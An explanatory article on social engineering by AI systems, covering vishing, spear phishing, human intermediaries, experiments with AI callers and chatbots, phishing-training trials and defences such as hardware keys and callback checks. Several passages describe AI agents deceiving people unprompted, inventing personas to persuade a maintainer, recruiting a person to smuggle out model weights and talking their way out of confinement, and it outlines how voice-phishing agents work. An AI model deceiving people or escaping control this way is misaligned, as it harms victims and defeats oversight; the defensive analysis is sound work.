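# Social engineering by AI systems through phone calls, messages and human intermediaries

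## How an attack can reach a computer system through people

Social engineering means getting a person to give information, access or help by deceiving or pressuring them. *Social Engineering (security)*, an overview from the engineering body IEEE, describes it as a centuries-old feature of fraud and espionage. Attackers use it against computer systems because a person who already has access can save them from having to find a software flaw. They can now use language models (programs that produce fluent text) and speech synthesis for part of the conversation. It is not yet clear how much this changes such attacks or which defences still work.

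Suppose an accounts clerk at a mid-sized firm takes a call from a man who says he works in IT. He tells her that he is moving her mailbox and that her phone will soon ask her to approve a login. She approves the request when it arrives. The caller had already bought her password from a list stolen in an earlier breach, so he needed only her approval to log in. The firm's log now shows her username, the correct password, an approved second check and the time, so the entry looks like a permitted login by an authorised user.

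The firm has the usual defences, and they all worked as designed. The firewall checks each connection against rules about addresses and types of traffic. The caller's connection was an ordinary encrypted web session, which the rules have to allow so that staff can work from home. The malware scanner compares files and running programs with known harmful ones, but the caller installed nothing. The password check confirms that the typed password matches the stored record. Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof besides the password, confirms that whoever holds the clerk's phone tapped a button, and the clerk herself had tapped it. The deception took place in a phone call, which none of these checks examine.

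A better-equipped firm would also flag a login from an unfamiliar device or country. That might well catch this caller, but a login routed through the clerk's own town could pass, and the check could lock out an honest clerk on holiday. Some newer products analyze the conversation itself. Townsend (2026) reports in *Social Engineering Detection Moves Into the Live Conversation* that companies are adopting AI tools meant to catch deepfakes (synthetic imitations of real people) in real time. A tool that looks only for synthetic speech would miss the caller in the example because he used his own voice.

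### The human route and its three forms

Official definitions of social engineering have widened. NIST's *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, still lists older wordings that cover only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password. The wording from the agency's current guidelines on digital identity adds gaining unauthorised access and committing fraud. This wording fits the clerk's case exactly, but the older ones barely fit because she revealed nothing to the caller.

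The human route is a way into a protected system that runs through people with access instead of through a flaw in its software. Some writers call it a side channel, though computer security normally keeps that phrase for leaks through things like timing or power use. It takes three forms:

- **Voice.** The attacker phones, or calls over the internet. Voice phishing, also called vishing, is social engineering by phone call.
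- **Text.** The attacker writes an email, a chat message or an SMS. A deceptive message written for one particular recipient is spear phishing.
- **Human intermediaries.** A person performs a step for the attacker, usually because the attacker lacks the hands, the account or the legal identity to do it.

These categories overlap somewhat. An attacker has to recruit an intermediary by voice or text, and the clerk could also be called an intermediary because she performed a step. The term is most useful for people whom the attacker brings in to do a job.

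Some intermediaries know they are helping an attack, such as an employee who sells his login to a criminal. Others do not, such as a courier who collects a laptop from a reception desk and may think it is an ordinary delivery. Warnings and questions can work on unknowing intermediaries, who may stop when they learn the purpose or are even just asked to think about it. They do not work on someone who has already agreed to the crime. To defend against him, a company needs to limit what any single employee can access, and law enforcement needs a way to find him. Many people presumably fall between the two groups, because they suspect something is wrong but prefer not to check.

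Security firms report very different shares of break-ins that go through people. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, attributed 11% of the intrusions in its 2025 data to voice phishing, 6% to email phishing and 32% to software flaws, according to Hurley's *How one telecom company handled phone phishing and a CEO faker*. Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names and email addresses* (2026) reports that Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, put phishing at 37% and the exploitation of public-facing software at 33% for the third quarter of 2026. The Talos figures cover only cases with a known entry point. Each firm also sees only its own clients, so neither provides a good estimate of the share of all attacks that go through people. Both sets of figures suggest that attackers still often exploit ordinary software flaws.

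### Misuse and unprompted deception

Suppose the voice on the clerk's phone was synthetic and came from an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that carries out a task over many steps. A criminal may have set up a voice agent, which is an AI agent that listens and speaks in a live conversation, and told it to obtain the approval. Or somebody may have given an AI agent a legitimate task, such as retrieving a file. When the agent met a login it could not pass, it may have phoned the clerk with a false story to finish the job, even though nobody had told it to lie.

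The criminal's call is misuse. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. It contrasts this with misalignment, in which the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar distinction based on who bears primary responsibility, and adds that in misuse the system may be working exactly as designed.

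"Unprompted deception" is a more cautious name for the file-retrieval case than "misalignment". Shah and colleagues define misalignment partly by what the system knows. They use "know" in an admittedly broad sense, but an outside observer can struggle to establish knowledge even in that sense. "Unprompted deception" means only that the agent deceived someone without being told to, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* could say that about an agent in a 2026 test at the institute.

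The clerk can't tell whether a customer is misusing the AI system or the agent is improvising, and her best response is the same in both cases, but the difference matters to whoever runs the system. A developer can counter misuse by vetting customers, training the model to refuse harmful requests and watching for suspicious use. Vetting achieves little when the customer is honest and the agent improvises. The developer then has to rely on how it trained the agent, and the operator has to rely on limiting what the agent can reach, for instance by not giving it a phone line or by having someone check its messages before they go out.

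Evidence about one threat doesn't carry over to the other either. A gang's use of voice agents doesn't show whether an agent would lie on its own initiative, and we can't estimate how many gangs use agents from a laboratory test in which one lies. The two threats can also be mixed, as when Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That person would be a knowing intermediary with an AI system as the principal.

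The worry that a confined AI could talk its way out is older than language models. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played the AI in two text-only role-plays against people who would receive $10 and $20 if they kept him in. Both let him out. He later won one more and lost two, according to his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*. The rules kept everything except the outcome secret, so he published no transcripts, and he called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) listed social manipulation among the abilities that could help an AI escape human control, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8*.

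### What human callers could always do

A recent Dutch case shows that a caller can get attackers into a company's systems without any AI. In February 2026 a man phoned customer service at Odido, a telecom company, and posed as an IT colleague with an urgent technical problem. He persuaded an employee to enter a username, password and two-factor code on a fake copy of an internal portal, which gave the attackers access, according to IamExpat's *Odido breach*. That article puts the number of affected customers at 6.2 million, while ID.nl's *Politie laat stem verdachte Odido-hack horen in Opsporing Verzocht* gives the company's final figure as about 6.39 million people, including former customers. A voice expert examined the recording for the police and found that the voice was human.

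A first call made Odido suspicious, and the company warned its staff of a possible scam, but a new call the next day succeeded, according to Hart van Nederland's *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido*. Fluent Dutch and the right IT jargon seem to have helped the caller most.

In *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*, Whittaker (2026) reports that callers have breached Google, Cisco, the internet provider Charter and the phone company RingCentral in similar ways. He writes that the top voice-phishing hackers do not use AI, though it might make such attacks easier for less skilled ones. He has good access to hacking groups and years of reporting to draw on, but his evidence is not a count of how many hackers use AI. The Talos cases suggest that attackers may need little preparation. Attackers posing as IT support knew employees'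 names and email addresses and how a support call normally goes, but Talos found no clear evidence that they had profiled their victims any further. One victim phoned the attackers after a browser pop-up displayed a fake support number.

### What AI could change

So AI isn't necessary for any of this, but it could change the economics, possibly by lowering the cost of each conversation. *A Familiar Voice At The Castle Gate* (2026), an article by Dickinson Wright, a law firm that advises companies after such calls, says that a confident voice and the right names are often enough, and that AI cuts the days of research and impersonation to minutes. The best-known figure comes from IBM. *With generative AI, social engineering gets more dangerous—and harder to spot*, by Kosinski and Carruthers, reports that generative AI wrote an effective phishing email in five minutes, while a human team needed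 about 16 hours for a comparable one, roughly 190 times as long. IBM sells security services and ran the experiment itself, and the figure measures the time to prepare a message, not the money an attacker makes from it.

Much of the 16 hours went on researching the target to find personal details. Carruthers, who runs mock attacks for IBM's clients, explains that an attacker can learn from an ordinary job advert which suppliers a company uses, who reports to whom and what title an impostor should claim. A patient fraudster could always read those adverts, but with software to read them for him, he could research junior staff as carefully as a chief executive.

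A human caller can hold only one conversation at a time, while software can hold as many as its operator pays for. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) credits earlier research systems with showing that automated voice phishing is technically feasible and can scale. According to the paper, those studies mostly measured attack success, evasion of safeguards and cost, and did not examine how authentic the voices seemed to listeners.

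An attacker rarely needs a particular employee, so calling more people raises the chance of success. Talos found that the callers it studied were apparently looking for any susceptible user. If each call has a chance *p* of success and the calls are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* calls succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented *p* of 2%, five calls give about a 10% chance and a hundred calls give about 87%. Real calls are not independent, because one alert employee can warn the rest. A warning should lower *p* for everyone who hasn't yet answered a call, though at Odido it did not lower it enough to keep the attacker out.

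The fourth change is that AI can imitate a known voice, which most human fraudsters could not do. A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here's what to do* quotes a consultant who says attackers can now clone a voice live, so a fake executive can answer questions during the call. It also cites research by McAfee, a security company, in which three seconds of audio were enough for an "85% voice match". This score measures acoustic similarity, not the share of listeners fooled. Many calls don't need a clone, because an employee at a large company doesn't know what the man from IT sounds like and any plausible voice will do. A clone helps when the victim knows the supposed caller and that person has the authority to give orders.

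Voice phishing is growing. Dickinson Wright cites figures from the security firm CrowdStrike showing that such intrusions rose 134% in 2025, and that there were twice as many between January and June 2026 as in the six months before. The totals don't separate synthetic callers from human ones, so they don't show how much of the growth is due to AI. If Whittaker is right about the leading groups, much of the growth could come from people copying a method that works.

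### Whether technical defences can stop it

A common conclusion is that attacks through people resist technical defences. The report *Scam GPT*, cited in Schneier's *Use of Generative AI in Scams* (2025), makes a mild version of this claim, arguing that AI-enhanced scams need "social solutions in addition to technical ones". The strong version holds that technology can't help much, because the attack goes through someone who must have access to the system. Odido seems to support the strong version, since the company had two-factor login and the employee typed the code into the attackers' page.

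Odido had warned its staff the day before, but that failed too. Townsend reports little evidence that security awareness training works against social engineering in general, even though companies spend a lot of time and money on it. If neither machines nor trained people can detect the lie, the more promising approach is to stop attackers from gaining anything when someone believes it.

A technical control can stop the attack without detecting any deception if it takes the decision away from the deceived person. Phishing-resistant authentication, for example, leaves the user no code to pass on. A hardware security key holds a secret that never leaves the device. At each login, the browser gives the key the site's address, and the key signs a reply that is valid only for that address. A copied portal has a different address, so the key produces nothing that the attackers could use on the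 real one, even if the employee believes everything the caller says. Talos recommends such keys in place of the push prompts and SMS codes that most companies use.

Even the best login method doesn't stop an intruder who is working on a machine where the employee has already logged in. In one Talos case, a caller got an employee to start a session in Quick Assist, a Microsoft tool that lets a helper see or operate someone else's computer, and the intrusion ended in ransomware. Stopping that takes a separate control, such as blocking remote-help tools for staff who don't need them. An attacker can also try to register his own key, so Talos wants the help desk to verify employees before they enrol a new login method. For the same reason, account recovery, the procedure for people who have lost a password or second factor, needs as much protection as the login itself.

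Other controls stop a call before it reaches an employee. At DirecTech, the company in Hurley's article, a receptionist was ready to buy $500 in gift cards for a caller who claimed to be the chief executive. The scammers kept changing their phone numbers, so the company blocked the network addresses behind the calls, which were harder to change, and the calls stopped reaching staff. Attackers can disguise network addresses too, and DirecTech now also has a callback rule that requires employees to verify a caller's identity through a second, internal channel. Callback verification usually means hanging up and contacting the supposed caller through a number already on file. It needs no new technology, but an employee under pressure can skip it if it is only a rule. The control is stronger when the payment or login system blocks the request until someone else has made the call.

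## AI-written emails and chats tested on people

Hardware keys and callback rules matter most if people often believe the attacker. In experiments with text written by language models, researchers have measured how people respond to emails with a link, chatbots that collect personal details and conversations meant to change their minds. None of these experiments asked an employee to hand over access to a real system, so each covers only part of an attack.

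### A spear-phishing test from 2024

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) ran the email experiment in 2024 and reported it in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, whose journal version came out in June 2026. The team recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists around universities. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". The team did not tell them that these would be phishing emails or that it would track their clicks.

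An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o used these few details to search the web for each person. It usually read two to five pages, such as personal websites and workplace profiles, and compiled a profile that could include the person's current projects, interests and collaborators. The team judged 88% of the profiles accurate and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described somebody else. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on the profile.

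The team assigned people at random to four groups of about 25. The control group received lightly adapted spam about a research workshop, and 12% clicked the link. A second group received an email that the researchers wrote themselves, following published advice on persuasion, and 54% clicked. A third group received fully automated emails, and 54% clicked. For the last group, the researchers could correct the AI's profile or text before the email went out, and 56% clicked.

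These groups are small. For a click rate *p* among *n* people, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.54 and *n* = 25, that is about 10 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 35% to 73%. The difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 14 points, so the true click rate for the AI emails could be more than 25 points above or below the rate for the human ones. The paper describes the AI emails as "on par with human experts", which here means that the experiment couldn't detect a difference between them. The evidence for a difference between the AI and control groups is much stronger, since that gap is 42 points, or about three and a half standard errors.

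The human benchmark also has problems. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting error turned a large block of text into a link. Eight of the 11 people who received these emails clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. The difference could easily be chance, but the error leaves only 13 clean emails as a benchmark. All 24 emails used the same text, an offer to join a research project, which suited a group of students and academics. Heiding and colleagues expect such a template to do worse with a more varied audience, where individually tailored emails should have more of an advantage.

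The difference in cost is clearer. The team took about 34 minutes per target to research and write emails by hand, though it timed the work for only four targets. The automated process cost about four cents per email. IBM's human team needed 16 hours for one email, so estimates of how much time AI saves depend heavily on which people it is compared with.

The paper also estimates what an attacker might earn. The expected revenue from one email is the chance of a click, times the chance that a click leads to money, times the payoff. The paper's middle values give 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.73, against about five cents in running costs and a minute of the attacker's time. But the 2.35% is the median conversion rate in legitimate marketing, used because the team found no credible figure for phishing. With the lowest marketing rate, 0.6%, the revenue falls to 44 cents, and an attacker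 who could earn an average American wage would make more in an ordinary job. The claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable therefore depends on the assumption that phishing converts clicks to money at the median marketing rate.

Both models are now several generations old, so the click rates are out of date. The researchers thought that 71% of the 2024 emails needed no changes, up from 25% of a set from 2023, and current models very probably write at least as well. More people wouldn't necessarily click, though, because some ignore every unexpected email, however well written.

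### What a click proves

A click shows that someone trusted an email enough to open a web page. In this experiment the page was a survey, and the team measured nothing after the click that was relevant to a break-in. A real attacker usually still needs the visitor to type a password, pass on a code or run a file. Some pages attack an unpatched browser as soon as they load, but this also requires a software flaw.

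Many people who click a phishing link seem to stop before entering their login details. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large university. On average, 12.47% of recipients clicked, and 2.99% submitted their login details in the campaigns that asked for them. The two figures cover different sets of campaigns, so their ratio is only a rough guide. If the accounts had required hardware keys, an attacker could not have logged in with those passwords alone.

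Mail filters blocked none of the AI-written emails in the study by Heiding and colleagues. The filters did block some control emails, which the researchers excluded because they wanted to test people, not filters.

Language models may make better filters. The team showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 381 emails and asked how suspicious each one was. Claude flagged about 97% of the phishing emails, including all 51 AI emails from the experiment, which it had written itself. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of those 51. Claude raised no false alarms, but the set contained just 18 legitimate emails, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%, which would be too high for a company to use.

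### Chatbots that collect personal details

An attacker who can get the target talking doesn't have to rely on public information. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested this in a randomised trial with 502 participants. Each person talked to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three open models (two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and the smaller Mistral 7B) with four sets of instructions:

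- **Benign:** the chatbot simply talked with the user.
- **Direct:** it openly asked for personal information throughout the conversation.
- **User-benefit:** it first helped with whatever the user wanted, then asked.
- **Reciprocal:** it also helped first, but added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality.

Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot but learned only afterwards that the researchers had built some of the chatbots to draw out personal information.

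The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most data, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbot collected less than either, but far more than the benign one. The paper's abstract nonetheless calls the social strategies the most effective.

Participants trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the benign one and saw less risk in it than in the other two malicious ones. They showed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the direct chatbot, and one said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, although a few found its stories inauthentic.

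People also gave the reciprocal chatbot true answers more often. Zhan and colleagues compared some of the answers with the recruitment platform's records and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot and only four to a reciprocal one. An attacker who wants a reliable profile of one person might therefore prefer the reciprocal chatbot, even though it collects less information.

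People who were suspicious still answered, though some lied. More than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed something, compared with only 24% of those given a voluntary web form instead. The participants were paid to chat, which probably made them more forthcoming than unpaid people would be.

Most of what participants gave away was mundane, such as their age, hobbies, country and job title. These details could make a spear-phishing email more believable or help an impostor answer a help desk's questions. But they are much less sensitive than a password, and the callers in the Talos cases succeeded with less information.

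### Persuasion against expert humans

The malicious chatbots hid their purpose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) instead studied ordinary persuasion, in which the persuader argues for a position or cause. The preprint, first released in June 2026, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The table shows how much agreement shifted relative to that group, and how much more the AI shifted it than each type of human persuader did.

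| Human persuaders | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the humans except the ordinary crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. In coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them.

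The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence has a 95% interval of 11.3 to 18.1, which is strong evidence that the AI raised donations more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three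 times as effective, but that ratio is much less certain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

### From persuasion to deception

One result suggests that an AI system that wins arguments might also be able to talk its way into a company. Participants were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05), and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People who don't notice that a statistic about immigration is false may also believe a false claim that IT has to move their mailbox.

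The effects on attitudes faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading matters less to an attacker than to a political campaign, because an attacker needs the victim to comply only once.

However, presenting many facts is of little use in many attacks. An attacker posing as IT staff only needs an accounts clerk to believe that he works in IT, and 37 supporting claims might well make her suspicious. On the phone, an AI system also has to talk at roughly human speed, so it would lose most of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. A cheap system that only equals an expert debater would still be very useful to an attacker.

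The requests also differ. Participants who gave to Save the Children were passing on a small bonus from the researchers to a well-known charity, which broke no rule. An employee who gives away a login usually breaks one. Unlike a claim that a policy is a good idea, the story she is told can also be settled with one phone call, by asking the real IT department whether it is moving her mailbox.

The persuasion results make successful deception more plausible, but they don't show how often it would work. To measure that, researchers would need to have AI systems and humans make the same false claim to employees and ask for the same access. Heiding has since led a study of how 4,100 adults respond to AI voices, which is closer to a real attack. An AI agent has already invented people on GitHub to persuade a software maintainer.

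### Whether training protects staff

Companies usually respond to phishing by training their staff. Many send simulated phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this method in a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Each employee received one simulated email a month for eight months in 2023. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of lesson or, in the control group, an ordinary error page.

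Training helped very little. The click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups. After adjustment for factors such as the month and the type of email, the odds of a click were 9.5% lower (odds ratio 0.905, 95% interval 0.863 to 0.950). If untrained staff each have a 10% chance of clicking on a given email, a typical rate in the trial, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one person in a team of 20 clicks is about 88%. Lowering the rate to 8.3% reduces that chance to about 82%.

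The email's content mattered far more. A fake password notice fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a message about holiday policy fooled 30.8%. Training made almost no difference to how many people clicked on the holiday message. In the control group 31.0% clicked, compared with between 29.9% and 32.0% in the trained groups. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

One reason is that few people took the lesson. Only those who clicked saw it, more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who saw one but didn't finish. They may have been more careful to begin with, though Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because finishing a static page brought no such benefit. The hospital's separate annual security course had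 no measurable effect either, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

Earlier trials of training were no more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees by Lain and colleagues, 801 people assigned to training clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a slight benefit. But according to Ho and colleagues, employees who only got an email warning of consequences did just as well, so the benefit may come from the reminder rather than the lesson.

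More recent findings are mixed. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months of regular simulations with immediate feedback. This effect is far larger than the one at UC San Diego, but the paper notes that its design did not fully rule out other explanations. Click rates can range from 1.8% to 30.8% depending on the email, so if the later emails were somewhat easier to spot, susceptibility could appear to fall sharply even if nobody had learned anything.

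Hydari and colleagues found that employees who had clicked and seen a lesson were more likely to click again next time. Lasting differences between people explained most of this pattern, but an increase of 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points remained after adjusting for them. Every click at this university led to a lesson, so the data can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click. The choice of lesson seemed to matter, since pages that urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the increase. The analysis is from 2026, but the emails date from 2016 to 2020.

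These trials sent the same few emails to many people, so they don't show how trained staff would cope with a message written for each of them. Employees at Hydari's university reported 5.62% of the simulated emails. When one message goes to hundreds of people, that rate is enough for a security team to learn about it quickly and delete the other copies. If an AI system writes a different email to each employee, a report of one may not help the team find the rest.

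## Automated phone calls, from a research system to criminal kits

Unlike a phishing email, a phone call usually leaves a security team with only the employee's memory of it. In 2024 researchers showed that software could do the human caller's job, and by April 2026 criminals could buy a kit with an AI caller built in. There is good evidence that such kits exist but hardly any evidence of how well their AI callers work.

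### How a voice agent holds a call

A voice agent combines four pieces of software. A telephone link places or answers the call and carries sound in both directions. A speech recogniser turns the other person's words into text. A language model generates a reply from this text, the earlier conversation and standing instructions that describe the role it should play and the information it should obtain. A speech synthesiser turns the reply into sound for the link to play. The cycle repeats until somebody hangs up.

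The person on the phone hears silence while the system makes sure that they have finished speaking, then transcribes their words, writes a reply and synthesises the speech. Developers can shorten the silence by passing on each piece of the reply as soon as it is ready, so that the synthesiser starts speaking while the model is still writing. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, describe using this method in ViKing, a voice-phishing system that they built for research. In three-quarters of ViKing's calls, the silence averaged 2.1 seconds or less. People usually answer each other in well under a second, so a two-second gap before every reply sounds odd.

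The waiting time *w* is hard to get right, because a longer wait adds silence to every turn and a shorter one makes the agent interrupt people. ViKing tended to interrupt. Participants paused between characters when they spelled out a password or a long number, and ViKing often treated a pause as the end of the answer and started talking. This happened in 45 of 720 calls, including 15 attacks, and attempts to get a password failed more often when it did. One participant complained that ViKing treated any lull as its turn to speak, even when the person on the phone was looking something up.

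ViKing ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023. Newer models can process and produce speech without converting it to text in between, which should shorten the delay before they reply. *Sounds Vishy* (2025), a revised version of the paper, predicts that such models will make the attacks more realistic. Training staff to listen for long pauses may soon be less useful.

### What people told ViKing

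Figueiredo and colleagues tested ViKing on 240 people recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Both versions of the paper give the same main results.

Participants played a secretary at an invented company. A web page showed them facts about the company, some public and some sensitive, and they then took three phone calls. Two of the callers were harmless, such as a courier who needed the address for a delivery. The other caller, placed at random in the order, tried to get one of three secrets. It posed as the head of a partner company to get the chief executive's direct number, as IT support to get the secretary's password, or as HR to get her social security number. The researchers had made up the secrets, so nobody gave away their own. Participants did not know that the callers were software or that one call was an attack, although all had told Prolific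 they were willing to join studies involving deception.

The researchers ran the experiment four times with 60 new people each time, and gave each group a stronger warning than the last. The table shows how many people read out the secret. Each person received only one malicious call, so each group had 20 people per secret.

| What participants heard beforehand | Executive's number | Social security number | Password | All three |
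|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 18 | 14 | 14 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 17 | 10 | 8 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 8 | 8 | 7 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| A video urging caution and mentioning earlier phone attacks on the company | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Of the 240 people, 124 (52%) revealed the secret. This headline figure is an average over four equal groups, so it depends on how many groups the researchers chose to warn. The other well-known figure, 33% among people who were warned, applies only to the group given the strongest warning. Across all three warned groups, 78 of 180 people (43%) revealed the secret.

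With 60 people, a rate of 33% has a 95% interval from about 21% to 45%. The fall from 77% to 33% is far too large to be chance. But the last two groups differ by only five points, which is too little to show that the video added anything to the list of examples. The list seems to have mattered most for the executive's phone number. When participants were told only to protect sensitive information, 17 of 20 still gave the number out, presumably because they didn't think of it as sensitive. When the instructions named direct phone numbers, 8 of 20 gave it out, so companies may need to name the specific information they want protected.

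The groups took part one after another, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random. Some of the difference could therefore come from who happened to sign up at the time, though that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 43 points.

Of the 116 people who did not reveal the secret, 61 refused outright. Another 48 put the caller off, for instance by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking for an email to the company's general address, and ViKing hung up. Three gave false information, and the other four calls failed because of bugs. Putting the caller off is easier than accusing a possible colleague of fraud, and it worked without anyone having to decide whether the caller was honest. ViKing was instructed to give up when someone was unwilling, whereas a more persistent caller might have argued.

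It is hard to say what these rates mean for a real office, and Figueiredo and colleagues write that the rates do not carry over directly to the real world. Participants lost nothing by reading out an invented password, and they had the page showing it open in front of them, which probably made disclosure more common than it would be at work. But people who have agreed to join deception studies may be unusually suspicious. The results also exclude 20 people who let calls go to an answering machine and 19 sessions with technical problems, both of which a real attacker would often encounter. The researchers ran only a small separate test with human callers, so the main experiment doesn't show whether a person would have done better than ViKing.

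Only 46% of participants gave a positive answer when asked whether ViKing was credible and trustworthy. The paper's figure of 68% includes the 22% who chose the neutral answer. After learning that the callers were software, 82% said that they had suspected this at once or within a few exchanges. Since 52% gave the secret away, at least 34% must have both reported this suspicion and given the secret away. Some may have been thinking of one of the harmless calls, and hindsight may have influenced others. Still, many companies use automated callers for honest purposes, and the results suggest that recognising a synthetic voice doesn't necessarily make someone refuse the caller's request.

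ViKing's attacks lasted 109 seconds on average and cost about 39 cents each. Speech synthesis accounted for 72% of that cost. If each call costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of one success is *c*/*p*. That gives about 50 cents for the group without a warning and $1.16 for the group with the strongest one. These figures cover only the running costs of the calls. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) later examined whether an attacker would make money.

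### An agent with a cooperative victim

ViKing's task ended once it obtained the secret, but a thief still has to log in and take something, often before a one-time code expires. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested whether a voice agent could do this part too. Their agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o to hold the conversation and could control a web browser. It operated on real websites, and the researchers checked afterwards whether the transfer or login had succeeded.

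They tried five kinds of scam and ran each one five times.

| Scam | Successful runs | Browser actions | Length (seconds) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail login | 3 of 5 | 5 | 112 | $0.28 |
| Instagram login | 2 of 5 | 4 | 77 | $0.19 |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | 2 of 5 | 16 | 122 | $0.12 |
| Bank transfer | 1 of 5 | 26 | 183 | $2.51 |
| Fake tax official asking for a gift card | 1 of 5 | 13 | 86 | $0.17 |

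Altogether, 9 of the 25 runs succeeded, or 36%. A researcher played a credulous victim who gave the agent whatever it asked for, including passwords and one-time codes. In the published bank call, the victim's only resistance was to ask "What?" before handing over the login. The 36% therefore measures how often the software can complete the scam when the victim cooperates fully, not the share of people it fooled. Fang and colleagues say they did not study persuasion, whereas ViKing's experiment measures how often people cooperate.

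The chance of a successful theft is the chance that the victim complies multiplied by the chance that the agent then completes the remaining steps. If 30% of people give up a password, as in ViKing's most strongly warned group, and the agent manages the login 60% of the time, as with Gmail, the attack succeeds 18% of the time. The two figures come from different systems and settings, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why the rate of theft can be much lower than the rate of disclosure.

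Five runs are also too few to measure success rates precisely, since a scam that succeeded once in five attempts could have a true success rate of anything from under 1% to about 72%. The costs in the table cover only successful runs. If failed runs cost about as much, each successful bank transfer would cost roughly $12.50 instead of $2.51, because the attacker would pay for five attempts to get one success.

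In many of the scams, most failures came from transcription errors. The agent misheard a username or password, much as ViKing had trouble with people who spelled things out. The bank transfer failed because the agent struggled with a complicated website. GPT-4o is now old, and AI systems have become much better at understanding speech and using a browser, so these success rates are very probably too low for a current agent. Those improvements don't automatically make an agent more persuasive, though.

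### A contest at DEF CON

In August 2024, an AI caller competed against human social engineers at DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference. Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, describes the contest as the builder of the AI callers. IT Brew (2024) reports that two people developed the AI system and that the human team was JC and Snow, who had not competed in the conference's calling booth for almost 11 years.

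Each side had 22 minutes to phone people who did not know about the contest and collect as many objectives as possible. The AI collected 17 and the humans 12, but the humans won by 1,500 points to 1,450 because their objectives were worth more, averaging 125 points each against about 85 for the AI. Carpenter attributed the difference to the humans' cover story, which got them the most valuable objectives at the start of the call, while the AI worked up to them slowly.

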